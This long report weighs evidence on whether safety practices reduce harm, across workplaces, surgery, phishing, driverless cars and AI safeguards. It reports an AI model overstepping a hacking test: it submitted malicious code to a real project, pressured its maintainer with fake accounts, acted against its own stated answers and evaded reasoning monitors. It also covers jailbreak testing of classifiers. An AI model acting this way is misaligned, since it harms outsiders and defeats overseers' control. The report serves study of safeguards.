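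More time for testing wouldn't solve every problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model can do harm before release. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Earlier testing would also give a company time to change its plans before it announces a launch date.

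### What could make a finding binding

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

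An audit becomes a formality when the company writes the rules that the auditor checks. Shortly before California's law on AI safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a document to comply with it, separate from its voluntary policy. Gallagher considers that document much thinner than the voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards, and expects Anthropic would easily pass an audit against it. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of its voluntary policy, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved every risk report without asking whether the risk was acceptable, so Anthropic could pass the review despite a means–ends gap.

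Gallagher's model for a better system is financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Miranda Bogen, who had warned that outside testing could become a checkbox exercise, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need measurement standards and a way to report failed checks to people outside the company. Without these, an auditor whom the company hires and can replace will have the same problem as Chan's testers.

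The European Union has more power to compel companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $67 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If a six-week delay would cost $390 million, as in the earlier example, waiting is cheaper once the chance of receiving the maximum fine exceeds about 19%. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change the decision even if the company were certain to receive it.

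A regulator with few technical staff may also use these powers only to check that a company has filed the required documents, because that is easier than testing a model. The law's reach is uncertain too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the European and Californian laws, applies to models it has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Yet an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts testing such models beyond the law. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, which could provide a first answer.

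Published safety cases would work differently, by making a company state what its confidence depends on. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI's September pause shows the advantage of the method. The company had written down its assumption that the model could not reach the internet, so when an agent got online, staff knew which part of the argument had failed.

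A safety case is a formality if the company writes it after deciding to proceed, or if nobody tries to disprove its assumptions. Publishing it helps only if readers can see enough to object and the company has to answer them before training continues. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, but its own employees conduct both. A dated record of a review that stopped a run the company wanted to continue would be strong evidence that the reviews matter. The September pause comes close, but an agent's behavior, rather than a review, proved OpenAI's assumption false, and training had already begun.

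## What other industries learned by testing safety practices

Researchers outside AI have tested whether several safety practices that people dismiss as box-ticking reduce injuries, deaths or mistakes. Government inspections reduced injuries at work. Certification to a safety standard probably did too, though the evidence is weaker. A surgical checklist seemed to nearly halve deaths in one study but made no clear difference in a much larger one. Phishing training, which many employers require, achieved very little.

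### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after a bad spell anyway, so an inspection can get credit for an improvement it did not cause. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. The study matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, and picked the closest in number of employees if several qualified. It then compared how injuries changed in the two groups over time, so that lasting differences between firms would not distort the result.

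Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval from 8.3% to 51.3%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years.

The researchers counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, instead of using the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often order a firm to keep fuller logs, so its recorded injuries can rise even as it becomes safer.

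The researchers found no sign that such inspections destroy jobs, as their critics say they do. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimates for employment ranged from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, which nearly rules out job losses on average. The estimates for sales were much less precise and are compatible with a fall of 8.4%.

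The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, and a few skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group.

A later study of federal inspections largely avoids this problem because the federal agency, OSHA, had used a lottery to choose among workplaces with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. According to a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the sample covered 13,251 workplaces and an inspection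 cost OSHA about $3,400. OSHA therefore spent about $1,400 for each serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Johnson and colleagues estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

Research elsewhere mostly agrees. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with an interval from 3% to 43%. Few of the studies used random selection, so the 9% figures are probably a better guide. Results for compensation claims were mixed.

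This evidence doesn't show why inspections work, but Levine suggested that a firm may fix the violation an inspector finds, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety afterward.

### Certified companies

A company can also pay a private auditor to certify that it follows a safety standard. One widely used standard was OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. It required certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate, so a company with good paperwork could in principle be certified even if its factory was dangerous.

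In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested whether certified workplaces are safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which is a selection effect, or because the work of getting certified may prevent injuries. Suppose uncertified factories have a steady 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, while another group has 4 before certification and 3.2 after. The certified group now has 36% fewer injuries than the uncertified factories, but certification reduced its injuries by only 20%. A company deciding whether to seek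 a certificate needs the 20% figure, but a customer choosing a supplier can use the 36% figure, because it doesn't matter to the customer why the supplier is safer.

The researchers found evidence of both effects, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, a podcast episode about the study. BSI, a company that sells certification, reports that the study covered about 300 certified workplaces and that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%.

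BSI calls this conclusive proof, which is too strong, because the companies chose whether and when to seek certification. A new factory manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and repair the machines in the same year, and the certificate would then get credit for the effects of the repairs.

Levine's testimony describes a worse version of this problem. OSHA runs a voluntary program that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. If 100 average firms adopt the program's methods and the methods do nothing, injuries will still fall by chance at some of the firms. Only those firms can join, so the program will appear to have reduced its members' injuries. OHSAS 18001 had no such entry requirement, so the certification study is less prone to this error.

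### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity and allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether every sponge and needle is accounted for. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it.

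In 2010, Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, nearly all those doing surgery in Ontario |
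| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Source of results | Trained data collectors at each hospital | Administrative health records |
| Introduction of the checklist | A local leader, training and feedback on weak points | Varied by hospital, with no required team training |

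The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 20%, but not with anything close to 50%. If the small difference in the table was real, it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths in 106,370 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of a surgical team's time.

Supporters of the checklist tend to blame poor adoption. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these self-reported figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. That comparison is unreliable because teams may skip items in an emergency, when the patient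 is more likely to die anyway.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the fall in complications, but staff could have known about the study without an observer present. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though the share of patients for whom staff took all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%. Those measures can't easily explain the drop, but better teamwork or chance could.

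Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their risk of dying was lower. About 61% of the operations were outpatient. Even in the first study, the fall in the death rate at hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. But low risk can't be the whole explanation. Among emergency patients in Ontario, the risk of death fell only from 4.51% before the checklist to 4.12% afterward, which was not significant either. Complications fell significantly at the rich-country hospitals in the first study but hardly changed in Ontario, although administrative records may miss some.

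Poor adoption and a weak first study probably both contributed, and the Ontario data cannot separate their effects. The Ontario study is more useful to a health minister because it tested what happens when a government makes ordinary hospitals report that they use a checklist. The earlier results are still encouraging for a hospital willing to train its teams. In a reply published by Longwoods, critics including one who helped lead the checklist's introduction in Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and worried that publishing it would harm patients.

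### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers require a yearly online course about phishing. They also send fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

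The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of fake emails in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

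A phishing attacker may need only one person to click. If an email goes to 20 people who each independently have a 15% chance of clicking, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If training lowers each person's chance to 13.3%, the chance that someone clicks is still 94%.

The trial also helps explain why the training did so little. Only employees who clicked saw it, about 10% in a typical round. Between 37% and 51% of training sessions, depending on the type of page, ended as soon as they began, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but didn't finish it. The exercise may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it.

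The yearly course did no better. Employees who had just taken it were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial of the training pages because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern, but earlier research suggests that people forget such training within months.

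The critics were largely right about this training. Employers use it partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and it can do that while barely reducing the danger, so it is a good example of a means–ends gap. The trial covered one organization and counted only clicks, so it could have missed other benefits, such as staff reporting suspicious emails sooner. But Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organization that found no benefit and some sign of harm.

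Ho and colleagues suggest spending on technical protection instead, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website, though their trial did not test this. UC San Diego Health has kept its training. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that its security chief, Scott Currie, combines technology with training because even a filter that is 99.9% effective could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month. That volume is a good reason to want alert employees, but it isn't evidence that this training helps.

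### What the successful practices had in common

Enforcement, a change at the point of risk, and actual adoption seem to distinguish the practices that worked from those that didn't. But four practices are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known.

Enforcement helped when somebody checked the work itself. A Cal/OSHA inspector walks through the factory and can see a missing machine guard. Ontario's government also put pressure on hospitals, but it collected a percentage that each hospital calculated for itself. A hospital could satisfy the government by ticking the boxes without having the conversation they were supposed to record. But enforcement can't make an ineffective practice work. The yearly phishing course didn't work, even though it was compulsory and about 84% of employees were up to date with it at any given time.

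The best evidence for changing practice at the point of risk comes from the use of antibiotics in the first checklist study. Three of the eight hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where patients often faced delays before surgery. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The study can't prove that better antibiotic use caused the drop, but antibiotics are known to prevent such infections. A phishing training page, by contrast, appears after the employee's mistake and depends on the employee remembering it weeks later.

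Getting people to adopt a safety practice takes more than telling them to use it. Urbach and colleagues noted that, apart from the original study, the studies showing large benefits from surgical checklists had either added extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks. The Woolworths trial fits this pattern, since injuries fell significantly only in stores whose leaders attended workshops. A company that copies the paperwork but leaves out the training may not get the benefit.

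### How far these results apply to AI

All of these studies relied on harm that happens often. In the federal inspection study, the 2.4 injuries avoided per workplace were 9% of the total, so a workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries over five years without an inspection. Even 200,000 operations in Ontario were not enough to settle whether a small fall in deaths was real, and catastrophes caused by advanced AI models are far too rare to count like this.

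AI systems also change much faster than factories. The benefit of a California inspection lasted at least five years, perhaps because repairs to machines last. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and safeguards that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

Workplace inspectors also have decades of experience with the hazards they look for. Levine argued that the fall in injuries was indirect evidence that the rules behind the inspections were reasonably well designed. An inspector at an AI company would enforce rules that nobody has tested in this way. The certification study is encouraging for the procedural audits that companies such as Anthropic have promised, but only if the procedures address the real dangers.

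The phishing trial may be the closest match for AI misuse, because in both cases the danger comes from people who adapt. About 17 times as many people fell for the most persuasive fake email as for the least persuasive one, a much larger difference than training made. A safeguard that stops most of today's harmful requests could similarly fail once users find better wording, so a company would need to keep testing it against new attacks.

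## Which AI safeguards have been shown to reduce harm

Few AI safety practices have been tested by counting injuries or deaths, as factory inspections and surgical checklists have. Driverless cars are the main exception, because crashes are common enough to count and companies must report them. For filters and similar safeguards, the best evidence is usually a change in a proxy measure, such as how often attacks succeed. Neither kind of evidence supports a New York City law that makes employers audit their hiring software.

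### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and Waymo's taxis had about 3. Waymo's count includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

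Waymo built the human figure from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most. It also raised the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer serious injuries and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo did not correct the human rates for underreporting in those comparisons.

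This is the company's own analysis, and Waymo gains customers and permits if people believe it. But outsiders can check much of it, because federal rules require Waymo to report any crash with an alleged injury, the company publishes the data behind its figures, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a smaller, separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached the conclusion in its title after counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles.

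The average human driver is also a fairly low benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober professional in a new car would set a higher standard. Waymo says no public data would let it compare its cars with human taxi drivers across the same range of crashes. It also could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

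The comparison shows that the whole system is safer than human drivers, but not which safety practice made it so. For example, Waymo prepares a safety case before releasing new driving software. Finding out whether the safety case prevented any crashes would require comparing Waymo's cars with similar cars developed without one. A computer driver might be much safer than the average human even if its safety case were a formality, because it never drinks or gets tired.

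Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This could mean that the cars are good at detecting cross traffic but can do less about a driver who hits them from behind. The difference narrows down the cause only a little, because it doesn't separate the contributions of the sensors, the software and the testing. Critics who call Waymo's safety effort theater still have to explain the low number of injuries.

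### Filters that block dangerous requests

A chatbot has no obvious human equivalent to compare it with, so its developers usually compare a protected model with an unprotected one. Anthropic has done this with classifiers, programs that monitor exchanges between a user and a model and block those that look dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of its classifiers on jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training. The classifiers resisted a wide range of them, including kinds of attack absent from the training data. The protection raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

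*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange, and a more capable classifier backs it up. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different questions, but found none that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The newer system also added only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. If the previous system added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%. It refused 0.05% of real queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower, but it could still be up to 500,000 harmless requests in every billion. This 2026 rate is a share of all queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure, which is an increase across conversations.

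These results address the common complaint that nobody checks what would happen without safeguards. But Anthropic tested its own product, and its testers were trying to break the filter, not to build a weapon. The blocked attempts therefore show that the filter makes misuse harder, but not that it has stopped anyone who would otherwise have caused harm.

The results can also go out of date quickly, because a filter's score only measures its performance against the attacks available when it was tested. In February 2026, a month after the second paper, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

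Filters that run alongside a model are little use once people can download the model and run it themselves. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes an October 2026 test of this method on open-weight models that work with proteins. The institute found that the method removed dangerous abilities without much damage to useful ones, but further training might restore the dangerous abilities.

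### Whether the danger is real

How much harm a filter prevents depends partly on how much harm people could do without it. Suppose n people try to make something dangerous. Let h be the amount by which an unprotected AI model raises each person's chance of success, and b the share of that increase that the filter removes. The number of successes the filter prevents is then

n × h × b

If 1,000 people try to do something harmful and a model raises each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points, a filter that removes 90% of that increase prevents 18 successes. If the model gives no real help, the filter prevents none, however well it performs against testers.

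Red-teaming provides evidence about b. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that provides evidence about h. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

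Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Leading models outperform experts on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

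The filters may still guard against a real risk. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also tended to get further before they failed. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025 and people with little training, so newer models may help more, and people who already know how to run a laboratory may benefit more.

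Both groups in the trial worked without safety classifiers, so the difference between them measures how much AI adds to the danger, not how well a safeguard reduces it. Testing the classifiers would have required a third group using the same models with them switched on. Even then, the researchers could have seen a benefit only if the models had helped people without the classifiers. Companies and critics are therefore both mistaken if they cite this trial as proof that the safeguards do or don't work.

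### Telling a model that its target is real

UK AISI has tested giving a model the facts and relying on its judgment, a control that takes far fewer resources. The idea came from an accident in July 2026, when the institute was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on, as was standard for these tests, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

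In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

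In its written reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

A model on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated replies from websites and other systems, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs,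 they stopped the task and asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its assignment.

With about four additions, the model gave more right answers than wrong ones. But even with all 16, it still went on to attack in every run the researchers observed.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is too high for a control that protects real people. The test may understate how well a prohibition works, because developers would normally put one in the instructions at the start of a task, and here it contradicted other parts of the summary.

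The model's answers differed from its actions, which suggests that questioning a model is not enough to test such controls. A developer who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that the extra information worked. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions clearly differed in just three models, including Mythos 5.

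The same report includes a larger test of 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or fewer for three newer Anthropic models. After studying a similar incident of its own, Anthropic suggested that changes in training had made its models' reasoning less biased, and the lower attack rates fit this explanation.

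But the newer models also mentioned far more often that they might be undergoing an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether training had improved the models' behavior or their ability to recognize a test.

The incidents also exposed weaknesses in two other safeguards, pre-release auditing and monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had not detected misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. In Anthropic's own incident, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning gave an innocent explanation for its actions.

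UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. It doesn't take a randomized trial to show that this would prevent a repeat of the July attack, because a model can't harm a real maintainer it can't reach, regardless of its reasoning about the situation. But the barrier must have no gaps, which is hard to achieve. In September, an agent got through OpenAI's network filtering.

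### New York City's hiring audits

Audits of hiring software have a longer record than most AI safety practices because New York City began requiring them in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tools.

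For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and applicant notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so the rate may be different for restaurants or warehouses.

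Few employers posted an audit partly because they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, so outsiders can't count the employers that break the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

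Some employers also had a reason to hide their results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The city sets no minimum, but under a federal rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. Posting a ratio of 0.7 could give evidence to someone who wants to sue. Failing to post costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

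Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. In the audits that employers posted, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of that standard. This is consistent with selective publication, but it could also mean that employers with fairer tools were more willing to be audited.

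The state comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025, the comptroller called the city's enforcement and handling of complaints inadequate, in an announcement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). City officials had particular trouble identifying violations when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

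Unlike California's random workplace inspections, enforcement had depended on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers have neither a count of the tools in use nor a full set of audits. The law did change some behavior. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That change helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased than it was, and no law requires an audit of those people's decisions.

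### The evidence for each practice

The table lists these practices alongside others that companies use, and shows which charge of performative work best fits the evidence. It leaves out the charge about companies' motives because this kind of evidence can't settle it.

| Practice | Best evidence on harm | What the evidence compares | Which charge holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless system | Outcome measure | Its injury crashes with those of human drivers: 82% fewer | None for the whole system; untested for any single practice |
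| Filters on dangerous requests | Proxy measure | Protected and unprotected models: jailbreaks became much harder | None so far, though the effect on real misuse is unknown |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training data | Proxy measure | Abilities of protein models: effective, but further training may undo it | None so far |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Proxy measure | No comparison, only counts of blocked actions | None in general, since alerts have led OpenAI to stop a job; monitors can still miss harmful actions |
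| Telling a model that its target is real | Proxy measure | Simulated attacks with and without the information: no change | It measures the wrong thing if developers judge it by the model's answers |
| Alignment audits before release | None | No comparison; Anthropic's audit missed a severe problem | It measures the wrong thing, at least in part |
| Safety benchmarks | None | Safety scores with general capability: about half rise together | It measures the wrong thing, in many cases |
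| Safety frameworks | None | Companies' rules with their later decisions: a mixed record | It cannot change a decision, in some cases |
| New York City's hiring audits | None | No comparison; 18 of 391 employers posted an audit | The work is not done, in some cases; where it is done, a bad result requires no change |

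## How to test whether a safety practice reduces harm

Staff at Woolworths called the supermarket's way of introducing safety programs "launch and leave." According to Oberg, they meant that the company started programs with little consultation and did not evaluate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar gap in AI. It found limited evidence that companies' practices reduce real-world risk, partly because of a lack of incident reporting.

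A company can do better by testing its safety practices one at a time. The steps below use the example of a confirmation prompt, which makes an AI agent ask the user before it deletes a file.

1. Name the harm as an event that someone can count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts and over what period. Here the question is how many sessions a month, among those in which an agent can delete files, end with the loss of a file the user wanted.
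2. Write down the causal chain from the practice to the harm. The agent has to recognize that it is about to delete something, the prompt has to appear, and the user has to read it and say no.
3. State in advance what result would count as failure. The company might decide to drop the prompt unless it cuts losses by at least a quarter. If it waits for the data, it will be tempted to call any result a success.
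4. Choose a comparison, such as sessions without the prompt in the same weeks.
5. Measure the harm, the side effects and the cost in both groups. Users may abandon tasks or learn to click "yes" without reading.
6. Decide whether to keep, repair or drop the practice. If users approve nearly every deletion, the company could try showing the prompt only for files that have no backup.

The company should also decide before the test what to do if the result is inconclusive. It might keep a prompt that costs almost nothing but require better evidence to keep an expensive practice.

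### Choosing a design

| Design | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of users | The harm is fairly common and the safeguard works user by user | Researchers count only the users who cooperated |
| Random assignment of teams or customers | The practice changes how a whole group works | There are too few groups, and they differ from one another |
| Staggered rollout in random order | The company wants the practice everywhere but can't introduce it all at once | Keen teams push to go first |
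| Planted faults | A person or program is supposed to catch rare faults | The planted faults are easier to find than real ones |
| Tests kept out of development | Developers adjust a system until it passes their own tests | Developers reuse the test until it guides training too |
| Removal trial | The practice is low-risk paperwork that the law doesn't require | The trial is too small to notice added harm |
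| Incident rates with known exposure | The practice is already in use everywhere | Something else changed at the same time |

Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the practice, so careful and careless people end up in both groups. Researchers lose this advantage if they analyze only the people who cooperated. *Road safety messaging trial summary report* (Centre for Work Health and Safety, 2021) describes an Australian trial that sent safety messages to food delivery riders through their app. Riders who opened at least one message traveled 3% slower than the control group. But riders who open safety messages may be more careful to begin with, so a fair comparison includes everyone assigned to receive them. Speed is also only a proxy for crashes.

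In a staggered rollout, 12 support teams might adopt a practice in random order, three each quarter. In the second quarter, the company can compare the six teams that have adopted it with the six still waiting. If a new AI model reaches every team that quarter, it affects both groups. A before-and-after study could not separate the model's effects from the practice's.

### How large a trial has to be

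Let a be the rate of incidents without the practice and b the rate with it. The number of sessions needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842. The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless practice would appear to make a difference in one trial in 20. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so if the practice changes the rate from a to b, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* (Bosomprah, 2013) gives the same formula for vaccines.

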